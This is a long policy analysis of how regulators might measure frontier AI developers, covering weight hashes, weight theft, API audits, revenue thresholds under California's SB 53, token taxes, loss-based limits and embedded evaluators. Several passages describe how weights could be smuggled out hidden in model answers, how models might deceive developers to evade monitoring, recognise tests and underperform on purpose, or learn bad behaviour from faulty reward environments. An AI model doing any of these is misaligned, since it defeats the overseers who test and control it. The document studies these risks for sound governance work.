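No authority would have a full list of the copies of a model's weights once they are published. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which The Rundown AI describes in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Amazon can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A download site might have a record of how many people downloaded the file, but not of how many copies they made or what they did with them.

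Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That lag gives regulators time to look for dangerous abilities in the leading closed models before anyone publishes weights that match them.

When a company sells access to a model, it is easier to check which model it is running if the weights are open, since an auditor can download the same file and compare its answers with the company's. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for hosts that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model, designed to flag an honest host no more than 10 per cent of the time. That error rate is low enough for a customer choosing a supplier, but too high to justify a fine. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that hosts can also cheat by recognising test questions and sending only those to the real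 model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software-only method works reliably against a determined host.

A ban on a particular hash would be trivial to evade, because any fine-tuned copy has a new hash. Even changing one weight in a trillion would produce a new hash while keeping all of the model's abilities. A cooperative company could prove where its copy came from by using a system like the one described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which saves hashes of intermediate results during fine-tuning so that a checker can later redo parts of the work in secure hardware. But someone who fine-tunes Ergo on their own machines has no reason to keep such records, and no authority would know about the fine-tuning.

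A smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs is even harder to trace, because its weights are entirely different and comparing the two files would not reliably show the connection. The smaller model's developer knows how it was trained, and the larger model's owner may suspect it if a customer sends millions of unusual requests. A regulator would probably find out only if one of them reported it.

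A stolen copy of a model's weights has the same hash as the original, which would be excellent evidence if the police found the file. But the thief won't show it to anyone, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. A developer that does know may be reluctant to admit it. The authorities would have to rely on the developer's security team or on intelligence agencies to learn of the theft.

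### Could hosts report like banks?

Tax offices struggled to trace wealth held abroad until governments made foreign banks report their customers' accounts. Firms that host models could report on model weights in a similar way. Many people who run large models rent chips, so a cloud company could hash the files its customers load and report any that match a stolen or restricted model.

Hosts would be less effective than banks at reporting, partly because people can run models without them. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Two ordinary eight-chip servers are enough, and their owner doesn't have to tell anyone what they run. Unlike money, a model can also be in several places at once, so a report about one copy reveals nothing about the others.

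Secure hardware can let a regulator verify an honest developer's model, but it is designed to stop the cloud company from seeing its customers' files, so the company can't recognise stolen weights. A legislature could require secure machines to disclose the hash of any weights they load, but a thief could change the hash by altering one number in the weights. Reports from cloud companies would mainly catch careless customers and those who didn't know they were breaking a rule.

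### Guarding the file

Weights are much easier to control before they spread. While they are kept in one guarded place, an inspector can check who can open the file, how many copies exist, whether the system logs each access and how much data can leave the building. The inspector can also hire skilled hackers to try to steal them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't provide for inspections.

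Limits on outgoing data work well against theft because weights are large. If a site could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte file over its network would take 100 days. But a popular service has to send out far more than that in ordinary answers, and an attacker who controlled its servers could hide pieces of the weights in those answers.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that a thief could steal a one-terabyte model in about a day by hiding it in the model's answers, if the site sends out a terabyte daily. Rerunning a random sample of answers would limit the hidden data enough to make the theft take more than 200 days, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. They tested models with up to 30 billion parameters and assumed that the thief had no other way to remove the weights, such as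 a portable drive.

Very slow leaks can still escape detection. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that some attacks that leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected over 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 270 trillion tokens to extract a terabyte of weights, so they would be fairly safe, but a few pages of output could leak a password.

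Companies already have a reason to invest in this kind of security, because the weights are among their most valuable property. Anthropic, for example, has researched servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data, to help protect its models. Unlike a cap on research, a safety rule would require more of something developers already want. Scher and Thiergart would go further and use strong security to keep the weights inside a single data centre, which inspectors could monitor closely.

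An inspector can confirm that the locks protecting a developer's model weights work today but can't prove that nobody copied the weights last year. A duty to guard weights also stops being useful once the developer publishes them.

### Why weights measure nothing

A hash identifies a model but doesn't measure anything about it, so a legislature can't base a threshold on the hash. File size is a poor substitute, because a small distilled model can be more capable than a large old one. The number of files is no better, because one training run can save hundreds of versions.

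A hash of the weights can identify which model a safety test measured. A licence could name that hash and require the company to serve only the matching file. But developers update their models often, and a strict rule of this kind would require a new test after every trivial change. The law would need to say how large a change triggers a new test. A hash can't show how large a change is, because it changes completely whether the developer alters one number or all of them.

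| Weights | Independent record | Few reporters | Common unit | Hard to hide or move | Hard to do without | Link to purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret weights at a declared site | Fair: signed hardware statements, if the law requires them | Strong: a few developers | Strong for identity, but no amount to measure | Fair: quick to copy, but limits on outgoing data help | Weak: an altered or distilled model can do the same work | Fair: the file can do the harm, but its hash doesn't show how much |
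| Published weights | Weak: no record after download | Weak: anyone may have a copy | Strong for exact copies only | Weak | Weak | Fair, for the same reason |
| The model behind a service | Fair: reruns, if the logs are complete | Fair: developers and hosts | Fair: a probability that answers match | Fair: undeclared servers and unlogged requests | Weak | Fair: connects test results to what customers use |

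A model can move from the first row to the second in minutes, through a theft or a decision to publish.

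## Deployment revenue

Deployment revenue is the income from selling access to a model or products built on it. It includes a student's $20 monthly subscription and the $50,000 a month that a software company might pay to send requests to the model.

AI companies also handle much larger sums that aren't revenue, including the money they raise and spend. A company files an S-1, which describes its finances, before it first sells shares to the public in the United States. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Press reports of OpenAI's 2025 accounts, summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put its revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs, including research, at $34 billion.

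Deployment revenue can also be a small part of a company's total revenue. Google, for example, earns most of its money from advertising. Deployment revenue differs from the number of tokens a company serves, because a company that halves its price and serves twice as many tokens earns the same revenue.

### Who else records it

Most deployment revenue leaves a record outside the company. Banks and card firms record subscription payments. Business customers deduct their AI bills from taxable profit, so they have as much reason to record them as employers have to record wages. Auditors sign off on the developer's accounts, and tax authorities can also check them. Cash payments, which make self-employment income so hard to verify, are very rare.

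Anthropic's sales are especially easy to check. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's revenue flows through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An authority could confirm a large part of the total by asking those three companies. They compete with Anthropic for users, which gives them little reason to help it cheat, although Amazon and Google have invested in it.

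Unlike most taxpayers who understate their income, a developer that understated its revenue to a regulator would also have to understate it to investors, who value fast-growing companies largely by their sales.

Revenue is much less open to interpretation than profit. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, mostly because an accounting rule required it to record the rising value of notes it had issued. Its operating loss was $693 million, while its adjusted profit, which excludes items such as paying staff in shares, was $1.6 billion. Revenue was $16.3 billion under all three measures.

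Accountants still have some choice in how they record revenue. If a customer pays $100 through a marketplace that keeps $15, the developer might record $100 of revenue and $15 of costs, or only $85 of revenue, depending on whether it or the marketplace counts as the seller. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected American regulators to examine this choice. A company with $520 million in sales, half of them through marketplaces charging the same 15%, could report $481 million by subtracting the fees. The difference would matter only to a company close to a legal threshold.

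### California's $500 million test

SB 53 applies its revenue test of $500 million in the preceding calendar year only to companies that have already met its compute test. The total includes the revenue of affiliates, which AGORA's copy of the text defines as any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. The group's sales unrelated to AI therefore count too.

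A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic facts about a model when it releases it, such as the intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A larger developer must also publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments at release and send the state regular summaries about internal use of its models.

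The revenue test spares start-ups most of the paperwork, and outsiders can check it more easily than the compute test. But the $500 million threshold owed more to politics than to evidence about risk. A California State Assembly analysis lists the increase from $100 million among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The same set of changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

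Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, written before the bill passed, objects that a 10^26-operation model is no safer when a small company trains it. It also argues that a sharp threshold discourages growth and that the $500 million revenue test reaches far beyond AI, since about 9,100 American companies had sales above that level in 2024. The last concern is minor, because the test affects a bank or retailer only if it trains a frontier model, and the article expects most such companies to license one instead.

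The objection about small companies is more serious. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $160 million at $2 per H100-hour and 35 per cent utilisation. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors could afford several such runs before selling anything.

The test uses the previous year's revenue, so it can also miss fast-growing companies. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times its revenue a year earlier. If a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue in 2027 grew that fast, it would have more than $5 billion in 2028 and still count as small until January 2029.

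### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for attaching rules to companies rather than models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model is a poor target for regulation because its boundaries keep changing. For example, a developer can connect dozens of small models, each below a compute threshold, into one powerful system.

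Models that each pass a safety test alone could still be dangerous together. For example, a company might have a highly capable agent that knows no secret biology and a much weaker model trained on unpublished data about biological weapons. Other risks don't involve a model's properties, such as a spy stealing a training method or an executive quietly scrapping an internal safety committee.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see AI companies as more like banks than drugmakers. Regulators approve drugs because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does after shipping it, but they supervise banks because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail. If supervised like a bank, an AI company could report at regular intervals on all its models and on any major decision, so the law would not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one.

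Their sample law uses research spending instead of revenue. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The second condition would cover a new company before it has sold anything, but it relies on the company's own account of its plans.

One objection is that a company could split its research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. Their answer is convincing, and California already counts affiliates.

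They admit they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous models from companies well behind the frontier. This objection grows stronger as training becomes cheaper, because a company could eventually develop the same abilities for far less than $1 billion.

Research spending is also harder to verify than revenue. Payroll records and cloud bills show that a company paid its engineers and rented chips, but the company decides whether to count those costs as research or as the cost of serving customers. A test based on all spending on compute, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest, would avoid that problem, and cloud companies and chipmakers could confirm much of that spending.

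### Taxing tokens

In 2026, several people proposed special taxes on AI, mostly because they feared that governments would lose wage tax revenue if AI replaced workers. A government would have to measure AI use to collect these taxes, and a safety regulator could use the same records, even though the taxes are not meant to make models safer.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the tokens that a model processes for customers. At a rate of 10 per cent, a developer would owe 10 cents on $1 of tokens. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers by AI companies above some revenue threshold. The revenue would go to the customer's country, so a developer couldn't avoid the tax by moving its servers to a tax haven.

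The cloud company that runs the model would check the count in up to three stages:

1. In a black-box audit, the cloud company compares the developer's reported tokens with its own logs, without seeing inside the model.
2. If that fails, the authority charges a norm rate, based on the average number of tokens for that kind of model.
3. If the norm rate also fails, independent auditors carry out a white-box audit, examining how the model generated its answers.

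Suppose a developer reports 10 million requests and 12 billion tokens, or 1,200 tokens a request, while similar models average 2,000. At the norm rate of 2,000, the authority would charge for 20 billion tokens. It would still need a reliable count of the requests and proof of which model answered them.

Irwin and colleagues call the tax enforceable because the large cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and for what type of work. A cloud company could therefore report on a developer much as an employer reports wages. But Irwin and colleagues write that nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now the tax would need white-box audits, which companies will resist to protect their secrets. A developer could also understate its tokens by counting the same text differently or by hiding the reasoning a model does before it answers.

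A cloud company is a weaker outside reporter when it is also the developer, as Google is. A company that runs an open-weights model on its own chips has no cloud company to report on it. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of chips to find such companies.

Tokens are also an awkward unit because models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count varies between languages. Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens track the economic value of AI better than FLOP, because a more efficient model can produce the same text with half the operations. But they define the tax as a percentage of the bill, so in practice it is a tax on deployment revenue. If the efficient developer halves its price, the tax also halves.

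### Taxing the equipment or its use

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that AI able to do almost all paid work could gradually erode taxes on both labour and human consumption. They distinguish a tax on the stock of computing equipment, such as chips and data centres, from a tax on the flow of AI services that people buy. They are wary of taxing the equipment because doing so raises the cost of everything made with AI, and they compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They are more sympathetic to taxing services, with an exemption for businesses that use AI to make something else.

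*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), from the newsletter Economic Forces, agrees about the equipment but argues that the services tax becomes an ordinary sales tax once it exempts businesses. It says a narrow definition of taxable compute would let companies relabel their work, while a broad one would cover every device with a processor. It also argues that data centres could move abroad and that compute spending is too small a share of the economy to raise much money.

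The concern about raising money doesn't apply to a safety rule, and a high threshold keeps laptops and phones out. The concerns about relabelling and moving abroad do apply, as does the distinction between equipment and use, though for safety it leads to the opposite conclusion. Economists recommend exempting business use because taxing it makes production less efficient. A developer that uses its model to build a better model is a business user, so a tax designed on these principles would exempt the use that safety regulators most want to see.

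### A dangerous model with no customers

Suppose two companies train the same dangerous model with more than 10^26 operations. The first sells access to it and earns $3 billion a year in revenue. The second is funded by investors and uses the model only to design the next one. It has no customers or affiliates, so its revenue is zero.

Builder may well be the riskier company, because its model can start training runs and change code, whereas Seller's customers use its model through a restricted service. The table shows how the state laws would treat these two companies and a third that sells an older model while keeping a stronger one for its own staff.

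| Duty | Seller | Builder | Company that keeps its strongest model inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | No | Yes, and it must cover internal use |
| Publish a report when it releases a model | Yes | No, because it releases nothing | Only for the model it sells, if that crossed 10^26 |
| Send California summaries of internal-use risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
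| File New York's disclosure statement, from 2027 | Yes | No | Yes |

Builder's only regular contact with the state would be incident reports, and California defines those incidents narrowly. Most involve death, injury or other actual harm. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

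The state might not even know that Builder exists. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know a company's training compute to establish that the law covers it, but often can't demand that information until the law covers it. Users, researchers and journalists may notice problems with a public product, but they don't see a company's internal use. New York's disclosure statements help identify large developers but don't list the models they use internally.

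Kwon and Casper find that the rules on internal use are weak even for companies that the laws cover. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. Both ask for summaries rather than the underlying test results, and neither checks the summaries independently. A developer could also retrain an internal model every day between quarterly reports. The European Union requires detailed model reports only for models placed on the market. For purely internal models, its regulators mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

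Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Mills also reports that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

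Both companies earn far more than $500 million, so California would still treat them as large if they stopped releasing their best models. A test of the whole company's revenue is useful here because a rule based on revenue from each model would record none for those models.

A large company could even become like Builder. Anthropic's operating costs (revenue plus operating loss) were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $131 billion would last nearly four years without any sales, although its costs are growing and Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If such a company stopped selling at the end of 2026, it would still count as large throughout 2027 because of its 2026 revenue. From January 2028 it would owe California only a small developer's duties, with a stronger model and years of money left. Stopping sales would be drastic, but Mowshowitz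 reads Anthropic's filing to mean that its core business plan is for AI to improve AI.

### Other ways to have no revenue

A start-up can offer a model to millions of people for free and still have almost no revenue. The public release at least makes the company visible, and California requires a basic report from any frontier developer that deploys a model. Publishing open weights also makes a developer visible, but the income may go to the companies that host the model. Those hosts have the sales records, although they didn't train the model and may know little about its dangers.

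State laboratories run on government budgets. A laboratory could receive billions of dollars without ever earning revenue, and the government might keep its budget secret. Another country's tax office or auditors could do nothing about this, so chips and electricity are a better basis for rules on these laboratories.

Conglomerates have plenty of revenue, but it is hard to tell which part comes from AI. If a company adds an AI assistant to a $30 office subscription without changing the price, it could attribute $10 to the assistant, or nothing. It could also have one subsidiary develop the model and charge another a low price for it, as multinationals do when they move profits abroad. California avoids this question by counting the whole group's revenue. But its statute doesn't define "control", so a company with a large minority stake in a developer might argue that it isn't an affiliate.

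Sales also come after training, sometimes long after. Suppose a new company finishes a 10^26-operation training run in March 2027 and uses the model only internally until October. The company then earns $200 million from customers by the end of the year and $1.5 billion in 2028. California would first treat the company as large in January 2029, 21 months after the run ended. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, another developer could by then train an equally capable model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold.

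### How revenue does on the six tests

| Quantity | Independent record | Few reporters | Common unit | Hard to hide or move | Hard to do without | Link to purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's total revenue | Strong: customers, banks and auditors | Strong: a few developers | Strong, with some choice over marketplace sales | Fair: split companies, unless the law counts affiliates | Weak: investors can pay for training | Weak: shows size, not danger |
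| Revenue from AI alone | Strong for separate sales, fair for bundled ones | Strong | Fair: bundles have no separate price | Fair: internal prices | Weak: free or internal use | Weak: zero for internal models |
| Research spending | Fair: bills and payrolls, but the company labels them | Strong | Fair: disputed categories | Fair: contractors and foreign affiliates | Fair: cheaper methods | Fair: starts before any sale |
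| Tokens sold | Fair: customers' bills and cloud logs | Fair: developers and hosts | Weak: counts differ between models | Weak: companies can run models themselves | Weak: free or internal use | Weak: shows use, not danger |

A developer can learn little from payments about how customers use its models. Anthropic estimated in its filing that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules, according to Nolan. It had accurate records of these customers' payments before it learned of the violations.

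To close the gap that Builder exploits, a legislature could treat a frontier developer as large if either its revenue or its spending on compute exceeded $500 million. Builder could easily keep its revenue below that threshold but would find it hard to develop frontier models without exceeding it on compute. The state would still need to find Builder, which has no product on sale and might never report itself.

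## Capability tests and training loss

Legislators fear what a model can do, which chips, compute, electricity and revenue measure only indirectly. A rule could apply directly to any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It wouldn't need rewriting as training came to require fewer operations. But the only record of what an unreleased model can do belongs to the company that built it.

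### Measuring what a model can do

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that measures a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes one for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. Some developers list in advance the abilities they are watching for, in the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires.

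Such tests give rough estimates. Suppose 6 of 30 novices succeed without the model and 15 of 30 succeed with it. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 23 points either way. If a law set its limit at 25 points, we couldn't tell from the trial whether the model was over it. Halving the margin would take four times as many novices.

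General ability is easier to measure, because developers already test their models on hundreds of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmark results into one score using item response theory, a method from school testing. In its usual form, the method assumes that a model of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability

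1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The statistician then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

Anthropic runs its own version, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The reference page *Epoch AI* says the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

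### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. The tester shows the model text it has never seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its loss would be about 1.03 and its perplexity about 2.8, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

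On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures, which AI companies normally keep secret, going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques are ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on an enormous amount of text. If so, the quality of the predictor is the main thing to measure. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative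 abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so the model would be as uncertain about each token as it would be about a coin toss.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives Pachocki's practical reasons for using training loss in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Training loss summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and it stays informative after models reach full marks on benchmarks. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may bring its own dangers.

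A limit on loss also avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which developers can get under by making pretraining more efficient. A developer that gets the same predictions from a tenth of the operations still has the same loss. Kaplan agrees that loss now reflects a model's ability much better than total training compute does.

But nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted where on the scale each ability would fall. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be an informed guess about where the danger starts.

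OpenAI's loss is also falling quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. The company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, or about 17 months at the old one. The recent rate is estimated from less than a year of models, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the apparent acceleration is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

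### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called Pachocki's essay a valuable contribution. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The table shows his figures beside those in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Each company measured loss on its own code, so losses are comparable only within a company.

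| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but the gap in ability between them is about three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Epoch AI's public scores agree closely with Anthropic's, and the gap they show between GPT-4.5 and o3 is unlikely to be due to chance. The two sets of scores aren't fully independent, because Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and uses much of its data.

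Training loss can miss years of progress. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152 over the same period. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to better models, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. OpenAI's pretraining has since sped up again, so a rule tied only to pretraining or only to reasoning training could become outdated within a year or two.

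Pachocki's limits have the same drawback as collecting diesel tax from distributors. Measuring early is convenient, but no one yet knows how the model or the fuel will be used.

Kaplan also thinks a company could evade a limit on loss with almost no downside by making its loss look worse. According to 机器之心's summary of his post, it could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. The finished model could be just as good after reinforcement learning, so customers would have no reason to complain. To get a low score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and Kaplan thinks auditors would detect that lie more easily than a manipulated loss.

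His most worrying objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller raw models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, artificial settings where a model earns rewards for completing tasks. If an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training strengthens that behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

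Kaplan supports this with scores from automated audits of four models that went through reinforcement learning at about the same time. A lower score means less misbehaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. The evidence is thin because it covers four models from one company. Kaplan also acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its score without improving its behaviour.

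Stronger pretraining may also make models harder to monitor. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning as their loss falls. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. This is the main disagreement about risk between the two companies, and neither has shown which effect is larger.

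Pachocki hasn't answered the three objections one by one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) reports that, in an interview MIT Technology Review published on 7 December, he argued that perplexity is still a better yardstick than standard benchmarks, which are open to interpretation and can be gamed. His essay partly answers the objections, because it proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements, and Kaplan's strongest examples count against a limit on loss alone.

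Kaplan would keep training loss as an early warning and add three other measures: the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would struggle to hide a big advance from all four, but someone would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results. If such a rule had existed in early 2025, loss would have singled out GPT-4.5, while the capability index would have singled out o3.

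### Whose text and whose test

Comparing Anthropic's published loss with OpenAI's is meaningless. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, but Anthropic's code may be easier to predict. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even the slopes must be compared carefully, since a fall of 0.02 is 8 per cent of a loss of 0.25 but only 2.5 per cent of a loss of 0.80.

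Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 270. If one company's system splits the page into 300 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 250, the average is 1.08.

A regulator could solve some of these problems by keeping a secret collection of recent text, testing every raw model on it and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The company could run the test in secure hardware, as Google did in its 2026 trial, without handing over the model. But a company whose training data resembled the collection would still get a better score, and a developer could still make its loss look worse during training.

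Capability scores depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. Apollo Research's 2025 paper *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that by early 2026 AI agents would solve 54 per cent of the tasks in a software benchmark with basic tools and 87 per cent with the best available ones. A company that wanted a low score could use the basic tools. Anthropic's comparison of its models with OpenAI's has a milder form of this problem. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on an index and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own model in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one.

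A model can also do badly on a test on purpose. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and one that had learned that high scores led to restrictions might underperform, even if its developer wanted an accurate result.

Using capability test scores to enforce rules has much the same strengths and weaknesses as taxing corporate profit. Profit is what the tax is meant to reach, but the company works out the figure. Multinationals often report high profits to shareholders and much lower taxable profits to governments. An AI company could likewise advertise the score its model gets with the best tools and send the regulator the score it gets without them.

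Customers can test public models but not internal ones, so developers have less room to understate a public model's capabilities. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, almost 7 points above Fable 5.2, and the company could have withheld that score without losing sales.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers used to see a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm inside the company before anyone outside sees it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo tests models for deception and is becoming an embedded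 evaluator, so it would benefit from the policy it recommends.

Anthropic plans to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has promised to admit them too. Kaplan suggests that they could test the unreleased models most likely to speed up AI research. He would combine this testing with a waiting period after training, during which the company couldn't use a new model for its own AI research.

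To test ability properly, evaluators would need a company's best tools and its strongest unreleased models, including versions from the middle of training and versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* made this point in 2024, when Britain's AI Safety Institute had apparently received only shallow access to Anthropic's model. The post warned that users with more time might later bring out abilities the testers had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off.

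To check a reported loss, evaluators would need the training settings and the test text. If they could also compare the run with earlier ones and question the engineers, they would notice a strange change in the last days of pretraining. The same access would let them inspect the reinforcement learning environments that Kaplan worries about.

Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to prove them false, then publish the results. A developer might claim that it monitors every internal use of its models. Evaluators could disprove that by finding one unmonitored use, which is much easier than agreeing on a number for the company's overall risk. Apollo adds that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

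The first voluntary agreements, which OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November, fall short of the promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September.

California may require such access. Assembly Bill 1, proposed by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would lower SB 53's compute threshold and recast the law as the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Mowshowitz summarises the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. It would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and includes sections on emergency shutdowns and penalties. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor, and some OpenAI employees have praised the bill,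 but the legislature has not yet voted on it.

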